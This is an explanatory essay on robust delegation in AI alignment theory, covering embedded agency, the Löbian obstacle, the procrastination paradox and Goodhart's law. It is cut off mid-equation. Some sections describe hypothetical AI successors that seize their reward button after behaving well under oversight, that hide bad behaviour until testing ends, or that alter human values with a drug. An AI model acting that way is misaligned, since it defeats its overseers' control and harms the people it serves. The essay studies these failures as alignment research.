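# Robust delegation in alignment research: how hard it is, and whether to study it now or later

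## Robust delegation and the question of when to study it

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can hand its goals to a successor and have good reason to trust the result. The successor may be a machine that a person builds, a program that another program writes, or the same agent some years later. It is usually more capable than the original agent, which makes it useful but also hard to trust, because the original agent cannot check in advance everything that a smarter one will do.

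Robust delegation is a problem in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers in this dispute agree that the problem is hard but disagree about when to work on it. Some would work on it now, and others would wait until someone has a theory of simpler things. Others would never work on it, because they expect capable AI systems to solve it or think nobody will need the solution.

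The term "robust delegation" comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who in 2018 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose research was then on the mathematical side of alignment. They set out their ideas late that year in illustrated posts on the online forum LessWrong, and the next year in a paper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats robust delegation as one of four problems that arise once a theorist pictures an agent as part of the world it acts on.

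### Agents outside and inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He may not know which one he is playing, but he knows what each input would do in any of them. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

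Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, and she has no function to feed inputs into. Her choice is itself a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that this action was better than the others. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed picture of it. The usual Bayesian method, which starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that observation contradicts, doesn't work for her because she has no room for even one of them. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter and improve herself, and things can go wrong inside her as well as outside.

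Most existing theory describes Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program *q* that could be turning its actions into observations and rewards. It gives each program a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length, so simpler worlds count for more. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed so far, then picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards over the programs that remain. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, and every world it considers is a program, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because the agent and its environment are different kinds of thing.

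An embedded agent, like Emmy, has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts much like those of everything else. These traits are connected. For instance, a world far larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which events in the world are the agent's outputs.

From these traits come the four problems:

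- Decision theory is about how to choose the best action when the agent is part of what it is reasoning about and may even be able to work out what it is going to do.
- The problem of embedded world-models is how to make a useful model of the world that fits inside one small part of it.
- Robust delegation is about how to build, or become, a more capable agent that still serves the original goals.
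- Subsystem alignment is about how to remain a single agent, without inner parts that pursue goals of their own (a part whose only job is to raise money for saving the world might come to favour plans that make money and wreck the world).

Demski and Garrabrant warn against taking this division too seriously because they regard the four as aspects of one problem. Much of the later argument about timing depends on whether one aspect can wait while people work on another.

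### What robust delegation covers

The predecessor is the agent that hands over, and the successor is the agent that takes over; they may be the same agent at two times. In one sense the predecessor has all the power, because it decides exactly what the successor will be like, but in another sense the successor has it, because it is much more intelligent. The task is to hand over in a way that makes the successor reliably work for the predecessor's goals.

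Demski and Garrabrant's everyday example is royal succession. A king can choose his heir, appoint the tutors and leave instructions, but after his death the heir will meet situations the king never imagined, and nobody can ask him what he would have wanted. The founder of a charity faces much the same problem with the people who will run it in fifty years. So does a person who builds an AI system more capable than any person and wants it to help with human goals.

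Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why robust delegation is difficult. First, the predecessor may not fully understand its own goals, and an agent that cannot write out what it wants can hardly guarantee that a successor will pursue it. Second, delegation is worthwhile only if the successor has some freedom to act, including freedom to learn things the predecessor does not know. A king who insisted on approving each of his heir's decisions in advance would have to make all of them himself. Delegation can also go wrong without malice. Even a perfectly loyal heir might find that the king's instructions contradict each other. A theory of robust delegation would have to specify what loyalty requires in that case, which is not obvious.

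The predecessor and the successor can also be the same agent at different times. Demski and Garrabrant describe three forms of the problem. A human may want to trust an AI system. An agent may want to trust its own future selves, which is the tiling problem. A property tiles if agents that have it would choose to keep it when they modify themselves or build successors. Finally, an AI system may have to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. Ordinary planning involves a mild case of trust in a future self. Someone about to drive to an unfamiliar city works out the route beforehand but relies on a later self, who will know more about the traffic and the parking, to handle the individual steps.

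In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant argued that choosing a successor is the same problem as continuing to optimise for the same thing over time, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, with no special status. He was responding to the doubt that choosing a successor is as basic to agency as making decisions and having beliefs, since many agents never build another agent. He granted that the problem looks like a bit of a stretch when described as succession, but thought it looks far more basic when described as an agent keeping the same goal over time. In his view, people feel a difference only because they find it much easier to change themselves than to make a clone and change the clone. Demski then added a note to this effect, which also appears in the text edition, MIRI's *Robust Delegation*.

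Garrabrant's wide reading of robust delegation affects when to study it. On this reading, any agent that learns faces the problem all the time, so a theory that left it out would cover only agents that never change. If the problem arose only when humans handed over to machines, it would be reasonable to put off studying it until a handover was near.

It is less clear how far self-improvement and building a new agent are the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that someone who constructs a new agent, instead of relying on a future self, more directly faces the problem of value loading, which is getting the right goals into the successor. An agent that rewrites its own code already has its goals in some form that it can copy, but a human who builds an AI system does not. A complete theory of how an agent keeps its goals through self-improvement could therefore leave the human's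 problem partly unsolved, so it matters which of the two cases a result on "delegation" covers.

### The exchange of 2019

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, published on 26 August 2019, John Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solving abstraction would probably also yield solutions to embedded agency. Abstraction here means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to answer some class of questions about it. For example, a street map of New York leaves out potholes, water mains and street widths, but a traveller can still use it to work out the distance from Times Square to the Met.

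Wentworth uses "map" for any model that an agent has and "territory" for the world that it models. An embedded agent's map is smaller than its territory, so it nearly always has to leave things out. (A territory with enough symmetry might allow a compressed map that loses nothing, but Wentworth thinks most real-world systems are probably not like that.) The map is also part of the territory, so it can affect what it describes. If a traffic map recommends an empty road to everyone, the road fills up and the map is wrong. Wentworth hoped that a good theory of ordinary maps would show how to handle these self-referential maps as well.

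Self-improvement is harder still, because the agent has to model the whole process by which it makes maps and change that process to get better ones. Its goals are about things on the old map, and it may be unable to carry them over safely to the new one. Wentworth described "self-reasoning, improvement, tiling, and so forth" as the problems of self-referential abstraction "on hard mode", and placed them on a second level, where the theory of the first level should supply the tools.

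Demski replied in the comments under Wentworth's post. He had doubts about leaving self-reference until later, and their exchange showed that they pictured agents differently. Wentworth imagined the universe as an enormous circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it with a box drawn around it, which takes in information, calculates, and outputs a decision. Demski suggested thinking of an agent more as a flow through a fluid. He attributed the difference partly to whether robust delegation was a central part of the subject to tackle now or a part to leave for later. He agreed that it was hard mode but still thought it was central.

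Demski brought the wider term "robust delegation" into the discussion at this point, and Wentworth adopted it without objection. Wentworth's section on hard mode had dealt with agents that reason about and improve themselves. He discusses the human who wants an AI system to serve human values elsewhere in his post, under subsystems, where he says that a theory must be able to pick out humans in the territory before anything can learn their values. So when the two men agreed that the problem was hard, they were probably thinking mainly of self-improvement.

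In his counter-claim, he also accepted much of Demski's argument. He wrote that a theory of agents would eventually have to cover "dynamic" agency, in which a system repeatedly takes in data and makes decisions, and improves over time. Demski had largely convinced him that robust delegation was important, and he now called it a central part of the problem. But he proposed starting instead with "one-shot" agency, in which a system takes in data once, computes, and outputs actions directed at a goal. He expected that nobody would make significant useful progress on dynamic agency without first understanding the one-shot kind.

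Demski's reply was conciliatory, and softer than "study it now" suggests. He agreed that it could be easier to start with the simpler picture where that was enough to explore a point, and he saw no mistake in Wentworth's studying abstraction in that setting if Wentworth was making progress. But he suspected that the easier discoveries lay on the dynamic side, because fewer people had looked there. He even allowed that one might set aside the hardest parts of the dynamic picture, perhaps including robust delegation, as long as one still thought of agents as things that learn.

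By the end, neither man disputed that the problem was hard or that it was central. They still disagreed, mainly about what to work on first. Demski suspected that they had other material disagreements too, but the exchange ended before either of them specified what they were.

### Three meanings of "later"

People who say that robust delegation can wait may have quite different things in mind.

Wentworth thinks the study of robust delegation should wait for a simpler theory. Human researchers would still do the work, possibly quite soon, once they understand abstraction and one-shot agency well enough. He has kept to the abstraction part of this plan. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023) still calls understanding abstraction a "robust bottleneck" to alignment, meaning an obstacle that turns up along many different routes. If the simpler theory does not extend to agents that model and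 change themselves, waiting for it will have helped little.

Another view, associated mainly with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written about self-improvement, is that the problem can wait for capable AI. On this view, humans need to build systems that are able and willing to work on such questions for them, but don't need the answers beforehand. The wait ends when AI reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of how far the theory has developed by then.

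Some people who say robust delegation should be studied later may think it never needs to be studied. This view is natural for those who expect people to keep building and training each new AI system themselves, with no need for a general theory of how an agent hands its goals to a smarter one. Their case would fail if AI systems came to redesign themselves or build their own successors without close human direction.

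Demski's 2019 comments, a reply to Wentworth, mostly address whether to wait for a simpler theory. Someone who wants to leave the work to capable AI can accept everything Demski says about the place of delegation in a theory of agents and still see no reason for humans to start on it.

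## What makes robust delegation hard

A predecessor cannot foresee what its successor will do, and this leads to two difficulties. The first is logical, because an agent that acts only on proof cannot, in general, prove that a successor reasoning in the same way will be right. The second is specifying goals. The predecessor can seldom say exactly what it wants, and a more capable successor will optimize harder for whatever goal it was given.

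### Trusting an agent one cannot predict

A predecessor that could work out each of its successor's actions in advance would gain little by delegating. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves.

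Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect it to win, even though they could not predict its exact moves. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this gave them an abstract but well-founded belief that the machine was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Someone considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

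Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about whether to trust an agent. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent should be able to trust that its future self is applying its intelligence to the agent's goals, without predicting exactly what that future self will do. In formal work, this means that the predecessor may reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, using statements such as "whatever the successor does, it will have found good grounds for doing it", but not statements that name a particular action.

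Chess makes delegation look easier than it is, because winning is an exact goal and a chess program can only move pieces. A novice playing a strong program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A successor that acts in the world at large is not limited in this way.

The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help much, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its future actions will be rational, it also knows which policy its future self will follow. The theory therefore leaves out the interesting case, in which the agent knows that its later self will choose well but not what it will choose. To study that case, researchers turned to formal proof, which can establish a general claim about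 a program without listing what the program does. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine always returns its list in order without checking every possible list.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to describe agents that would approve building other agents very similar to themselves. The most straightforward approach ran into the kind of difficulty Kurt Gödel had discovered in mathematics. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares presented a simple version of the problem in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

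Their agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, which it does not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default action. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the agent need not be as clever as the suggester.

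An outside observer who believes that T proves only true things can see that this agent never does worse than its default. Now suppose the suggester proposes a modest, seemingly harmless upgrade in which the agent replaces itself with a successor that has a better suggester but the same rule, the same theory T and an equally good default. To approve the upgrade, the agent must prove in T that it is at least as good as the default, and it would naturally argue as follows.

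1. The successor's code shows that in any situation it will either take its default or take an action *a* for which it has found a proof in T that *a* is at least as good as the default.
2. If it takes the default, it does no worse than the default.
3. If it takes *a*, there is a proof in T that *a* is at least as good as the default, so *a* really is at least as good.
4. In either case the successor does no worse than the default, so the upgrade is acceptable.

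The trouble is in the third step, which moves from "T proves it" to "it is true". If the agent had the successor's proof in front of it, it could check the proof and would need no trust at all. But the successor has not yet found the proof, and the agent cannot tell which action the proof will concern. So it needs a general principle. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "T proves $\varphi$", it needs T to prove

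$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ that the successor might rely on.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It applies to any theory of the usual kind that is strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. If such a theory proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for some statement $\varphi$, then it already proves $\varphi$ itself. In symbols:

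$$\Box(\Box\varphi \to \varphi) \to \Box\varphi$$

The theorem follows fairly quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and that we add "not $\varphi$" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves "not $\Box\varphi$", meaning that T does not prove $\varphi$. But if T does not prove $\varphi$, adding "not $\varphi$" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves $\varphi$.

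If an agent accepted the principle for every $\varphi$, T would be inconsistent. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the principle amounts to the claim that T never proves a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem a T that proves this claim also proves that 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares give an example more relevant to the agent's decisions, in which $\varphi$ is the statement that every possible action is at least as good as the new default. T would then prove that the new default, whatever it is, is the worst of all possible policies.

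Under Löb's theorem, the agent can trust T only about statements that T already proves. It can therefore accept a successor's proof that an action is good only if it could have proved this itself, but delegation is useful for the conclusions it could not have reached on its own.

The human programmers can justify building the agent because they believe, from outside T, that T proves only true statements. Fallenstein and Soares would like the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument. It cannot, because T, if consistent, cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

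One workaround is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Start with $T_0$, which might be ZFC. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same principle about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_6$, since $T_7$ includes the principle that whatever $T_6$ proves is true. That successor can approve one that reasons in $T_5$. After seven handovers, the agent reasons in $T_0$ and cannot use this argument to justify another. A chain that starts at $T_{1000}$ reaches the same point after a thousand handovers.

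The loss of strength at each step may not matter much in practice. An agent that reasons in $T_6$ on a faster computer could outdo its predecessor at almost everything, because few useful proofs depend on the missing axiom. The escape is unsatisfying because the handovers eventually run out. An agent can't save them up by leaving itself unchanged, since Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical agent, and the obstacle applies to that rewrite too. They show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

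### The procrastination paradox

Requiring an agent to prove that its successor is reliable is too strict, but letting it simply assume so can also go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is that someone press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step, with the same code.

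Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. The agent presses by default and leaves the button alone only if it can prove that doing so is also worth at least 1. It reasons that at the next step its later self will either press the button, which is worth 1, or will have found a proof that leaving it is worth at least 1. The agent assumes that whatever its later self proves is true, so it concludes that leaving the button alone now is worth at least 1 in either case, and it does so. At the next step, the later self is in the same position and reasons the same way, as does every self after that, so nobody ever presses the button.

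People do much the same when they put off an unpleasant job because they believe they will get round to it. Each version of the agent justifies waiting by relying on the next version's argument, so no version has to supply a reason of its own. This reasoning is Löb's theorem applied over time. An agent that accepts "if I can prove that waiting is fine, then it is fine" can prove that waiting is fine.

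An endless supply of theories does not help either. Instead of counting down from $T_7$, imagine a sequence of theories that never ends, in which each proves that whatever the next one proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described such a sequence, and it is consistent: none of the theories proves a contradiction. But Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about every endless sequence of this kind that extends ordinary arithmetic. The theories in it can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, a system that includes extra numbers larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. They are therefore unsound, meaning that they prove things that are false of the ordinary numbers. An agent that reasons in one of them can prove that there is a time at which someone presses the button, although nobody presses it at step 1, step 2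 or any other step that will ever come. (A weaker form of trust avoids this for goals such as "do not destroy the world", as Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, showed.)

The paradox depends on unlimited time. If everyone knew that a certain day was the last, the agent on that day would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. A goal that lost value with each delay would also remove the reason to wait. But a person who hears the story sees at once that somebody has to press the button even if time never ends, and the agent's reasoning leaves this out. It seems unwise to rely on a method of justifying successors that gets such a simple case wrong, even if the case will never come up.

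Fixing either failure can cause the other. An agent that reasons in ZFC does press the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its later self is trustworthy, so it cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A proposal that only removes the obstacle, by giving the agent more trust in its successors, is therefore likely to bring the paradox back. If a proposal only prevents procrastination, by reducing that trust, the agent may be unable to approve obvious improvements. Researchers want an agent that can hand over to a successor when, and only when, it has real grounds to expect the work to get done, a balance that Demski and Garrabrant call a "narrow line".

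Researchers disagree about how much this matters for agents that do not reason by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor. They also point out that an earlier attempt to avoid the obstacle, which used probabilities in place of proofs, suffered from almost the same form of the procrastination paradox. Limits on memory and computing time do not remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners that have them. Armstrong, however, observed that the obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this point. Christiano thinks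 the obstacle matters little in practice. Löb's theorem rules out one simple and attractive way of justifying delegation, and the button story shows that some obvious replacements are worse, but the theorem does not prove that delegation is impossible.

### Goodhart's law

An agent that could fully trust its successor's reasoning might still have given it the wrong goal. The builder of a new agent has to supply a stand-in for the real goal, such as a written objective, a score or a set of examples. A stand-in that closely tracks what the builder wants may stop doing so once a capable agent optimises for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

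**Regressional Goodhart** comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose that the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The predecessor sees only a score for each option, equal to its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Differences in true value account for half the variance in scores, so an option's expected true value is half its score. The scores have no systematic bias, but an agent that picks the highest score tends to pick an option with a positive error as well as a high true value. The harder it searches, the higher the score it finds and the larger the expected shortfall. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, so the expected shortfall doubles from 1.5 to 3.

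An agent that knows these figures can halve every score and avoid disappointment, but it will still choose the same option because halving doesn't change the order. Correcting the scores improves the choice only when the agent knows more about the errors. For instance, if a second option scores 2 but its error has a variance of only 0.25, its expected true value is four fifths of its score, or 1.6. That is higher than the 1.5 expected from the option that scored 3.

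Demski and Garrabrant give an extreme case in which the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. An option that scores 10.5 is then almost certainly worth 0.5, because the only other possibility is a true value of 20.5, which is extremely unlikely for a quantity with variance 1. An option that scores −8.7 is almost certainly worth 1.3. A Bayesian agent would immediately recognize that the second option is better despite its much lower score.

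Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of the four types to deal with, but the Bayesian solution often takes too long to calculate. It is also reliable only if the true world is among the possibilities the agent considers, which an embedded agent can't count on.

**Causal Goodhart** happens when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. An agent that acts on the proxy breaks the correlation that made it informative. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to know what would happen if it acted differently, and how an embedded agent can work that out is one of the unsolved problems of decision theory.

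**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when strong optimisation leads to options far outside the range in which the stand-in tracked the real goal. Among ordinary players, height correlates with basketball ability. But a coach who searched only for the greatest height would find people whose height comes from a medical condition that makes it hard to run. Moderate optimisation doesn't reveal this problem, because the correlation holds well enough until the search reaches unusual cases.

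One proposed remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilizer starts with a range of options that the predecessor trusts on the whole, such as the things a sensible person might do. It ranks them by the stand-in and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. If the average error over the trusted range is at most *c*, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most *c*/*f*, since at worst all the error falls on options in the top fraction. With an average error of 0.01, picking from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 0.1, while picking from the top hundredth raises the limit to 1.

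This guarantee holds even if no one knows where the errors are. But it provides no way to obtain the trusted range or estimate *c*, and whoever sets *f* will be tempted to lower it to get better results. Demski and Garrabrant add an objection specific to delegation, which is that quantilization doesn't seem likely to tile. A quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, and it could well design a successor that optimises as hard as possible, which would remove the limit after one handover.

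**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when other agents manipulate the stand-in. If a king names as heir whichever relative seems most obedient, all his relatives have a reason to seem obedient until the coronation. An agent that designs its own helpers can face this problem even if it has no enemies, because a search through a large enough space of possible designs will find some that behave this way, whether or not anyone intended it. Such designs are hard to catch in advance because they have no reason to start manipulating until the testing is over.

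Demski and Garrabrant expect these forms of Goodhart's law to appear roughly in order as optimisation gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb, without measurements. The predecessor can safely test only the weaker successors. If the rule is right, those would show mainly the milder forms, so the predecessor could finish all its tests without seeing the form that matters most.

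### Pointing at values

Humans cannot respond to Goodhart's law by giving the successor their real goal instead of a proxy, because they cannot write out what they want in enough detail. They might instead specify the goal indirectly, by telling the successor to find out what they want and do it. Because the successor is more capable, it may do this better than they can.

In the simplest version of this idea, the builder holds a button and presses it whenever the successor does something good, and the successor tries to get as many presses as possible. A capable successor will realise that it could get more by taking control of the button than by working out what the builder likes. This is called wireheading. The successor may also behave well while the builder is in charge and seize the button afterwards. Putting the button in a locked box that issues rewards automatically, and even defends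 itself, does not change the successor's incentive, because it still gains by breaking into the box.

Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, suggested a change that does remove this particular incentive. The first kind of agent judges a plan by predicting how much reward the box will give out if the plan is carried out. Dewey's agent instead predicts the plan's results and uses the box as it is now to rate them. Suppose the plan is to break into the box and set it to give the maximum reward forever. The first agent predicts a great deal of reward, so it favors the plan. Dewey's agent gives the plan a poor rating, because the current box still rates outcomes by the original standard. Demski and Garrabrant found it striking that this one change removes the problem when so many ways of restraining the first kind of agent fail.

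But Dewey's agent needs something to put in the box, which brings back the original difficulty. As Dewey proposed, it can begin with a range of guesses about human values and improve them by learning, but to do so it has to pick out the humans in the world. A successor that recognises humans only fairly well might end up serving something that merely resembles a human, which would be close to wireheading again. A successor that correctly locates the values in human heads may find it easier to change them than to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug. A successor tasked with satisfying human preferences could have a reason to hand it out.

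Whatever the predecessor marks as the place where its values are kept becomes a target for tampering. The predecessor needs a "stable pointer", an indirect reference to its values that gives the successor no reason to tamper with them. Demski and Garrabrant cite work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that distinguishes two ways of arranging feedback. If the rating of a situation comes from within that situation, corruption there can inflate the rating. If the rating comes from a different situation, an agent can sometimes learn the right values even though part of its feedback is corrupt. The second arrangement reduces the problem, but a person still has to give sensible answers about matters that the successor understands better.

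The task looks no easier from the successor's side. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as wanting anything in particular, or it may want something that makes sense only given its mistaken beliefs about the world. An adult can also get it to say it wants nearly anything by asking the right questions in the right order. Even an adult with entirely good intentions would have to decide what helping the toddler means. A very capable successor might be in much the same position with the people who built it, and they would have to tell it in advance how to decide what helping them means.

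### Handing over to a self that knows more logic

So far, the problem of trust has come up when an agent rewrites itself or builds another agent. Garrabrant has argued that it also comes up in decision theory, even when an agent only keeps thinking.

His argument concerns updatelessness, which is easiest to see in a bet. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth $4,950 on average, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. But once the coin lands tails, an agent that goes by its latest information sees only a $100 loss and refuses. Its earlier self disagrees and would change the later self's mind if it could. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by choosing the policy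 that looks best from its starting point and following it whatever it later sees. Garrabrant called this basically the only known way to make an agent that has no reason to alter itself.

In the models where researchers can define updatelessness, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only empirical facts, such as how a coin landed. Its later selves are better informed but no better at reasoning. The first self can write a complete table with an action for each thing it might observe, and the later selves only have to look up the right row. The first self is still delegating, but to a simple table that it fully understands.

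The bet could instead depend on whether the billionth digit of π is even. The digit follows from the definition of π, so an agent that knew all of logic would already know it, but a real agent starts without knowing it and may compute it later. Its later selves therefore learn logical facts as well as empirical ones, and become more capable as they do. The first self can no longer write the table, because it would have to foresee every logical discovery and judge what to do after each. It has to choose a complicated program and let it run. That means giving control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, which is the problem of robust delegation.

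Demski and Garrabrant also point out that there are far more policies than actions, because a policy covers every possible series of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 different histories. If the agent can take either of two actions after each history, there are $2^{1024}$ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Updateless decision theory leaves the choice among them to the agent's earliest self, which has the least computing power.

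Garrabrant concludes that a stable agent needs a single centre of control throughout its life. This centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow at the start, and the agent must still be acting on its behalf much later, after becoming far more powerful. Nobody knows how to design such a centre. His argument shows that two problems are alike but does not prove that solving one would solve the other. It also covers only trust, since an agent in this position already has its own goals and need not learn anyone else's. Still, the argument makes it harder to treat decision theory as a separate subject that researchers could finish before turning to delegation. The exception is an agent that never learns anything after it has decided, such as Wentworth's one-shot agent, which has no later self to hand over to.

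## The case for abstraction and single decisions first

Wentworth argued for putting delegation second. He made the case for starting with maps in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and for starting with single decisions in its comments.

### From maps to map-makers

In Wentworth's example, a street map of New York works because some questions about the streets, though not those about potholes, translate into questions about the map. A traveller can find the distance from Times Square to the Met by measuring the gap between their symbols and multiplying by the scale.

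Wentworth wants a general theory of when these translations work. With such a theory, someone watching a cartographer work should be able to figure out which questions the finished map will answer. Someone studying a territory should be able to say which questions a much smaller map could answer. A builder with a street map and a map of the water mains should be able to combine them to decide where to dig.

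Most real maps are inexact, so the theory has to allow for some error. A computer chip treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, and noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong output. Statistical mechanics was the only field Wentworth knew of that quantified inexact abstraction. It predicts the pressure of a gas from a few summary figures, such as the number of particles and their average energy, without tracking each particle.

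All this belongs to what Wentworth calls level one, which also covers maps that include the agent itself. To plan, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took various actions, including ones it will never take, so its map has to mark which events result from its own computations. Other people may also read the map and act on it. Wentworth imagines a troll in the city's transport department who checks an online traffic map and closes roads to make it as wrong as possible. The map's makers can limit the damage by randomising their predictions, much as a poker player randomises bluffs. But this treats prediction as a game, which needs a scoring rule. Wentworth expects the theory of ordinary maps to supply that rule, which is one of his main reasons for starting with that theory. Demski doubted that the rule would carry over unchanged.

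Level two begins when the agent changes the process that makes its maps. Suppose a doctor in the year 1500 has the goal of balancing each patient's four humours. If she then learned modern medicine, she would have a much better map of the body, with no humours on it. She might decide that she had wanted her patients to be healthy all along, but her goal as written doesn't settle that. Besides the problem of carrying goals over, Wentworth asks whether the goals on the old map ever made sense in the territory, and the doctor's goal arguably didn't.

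The agent also has no neutral way to compare its old methods with its new ones. A traveller can check two street maps against the streets, but an agent can only see the world through the picture its methods produce. It therefore has to rely on its current methods while it decides whether to replace them, which is why Wentworth calls this level "hard mode".

Wentworth allowed that some kinds of self-improvement don't inherently involve abstraction, such as rewriting code to run faster without changing what it does, or altering a decision theory. His intuition was that these problems are usually easier, and he saw value in people working on them. The Löbian obstacle challenges that intuition. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the successor keeps the same formal theory and the same standard of a good action, so nothing needs translating, yet the agent still cannot approve it. Wentworth could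 answer that a formal theory reasoning about its own proofs is a map that contains itself, which would place the obstacle on level one. If so, level one contains a good part of the trust problem and is harder than it looks.

### What he would not postpone

Wentworth's level two covers only agents that reason about and change themselves. He puts two other pieces of robust delegation in the part of the theory he wants to build first.

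The first piece is translation between maps. A person who wants an AI system to do something has the goal on her map, but the system will act on its own map. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth discusses what he calls the Pointers Problem. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is an item on her map, and nobody has a general method for determining which part of the territory such an item stands for. This is the same as the Times Square question, except that the map is in someone's head.

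The other piece is recognising agents in the world, such as the humans whose values an AI system should serve. Wentworth puts this on the critical path, meaning that a full theory depends on it. So he would leave agents that change themselves for later, but have people start now on much of the work of pointing a successor at human goals.

That work has itself proved difficult. Wentworth once tried a toy version of the task on *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards food. Biologists have equations, fitted to experiments, for how it steers by the chemicals around it, and he looked for a very simple probabilistic model of the world in them. The equations for matching the model to the biology were linear, so he could solve them, but the answer was extremely unstable numerically because his definition of a match left too much open. He concluded that the obvious definitions of "an agent with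 beliefs and goals" leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One likely constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things around it, which is again a question about abstraction.

He does not think that the translation of human goals has to be perfect. Suppose that *u* is what a person really wants, *v* is the stand-in that her successor optimises, and the two never differ by more than ε for any option. Let *x* be the option that is best according to *v* and *y* the one that is best according to *u*. Then

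$$u(x) \ge v(x) - \varepsilon \ge v(y) - \varepsilon \ge u(y) - 2\varepsilon$$

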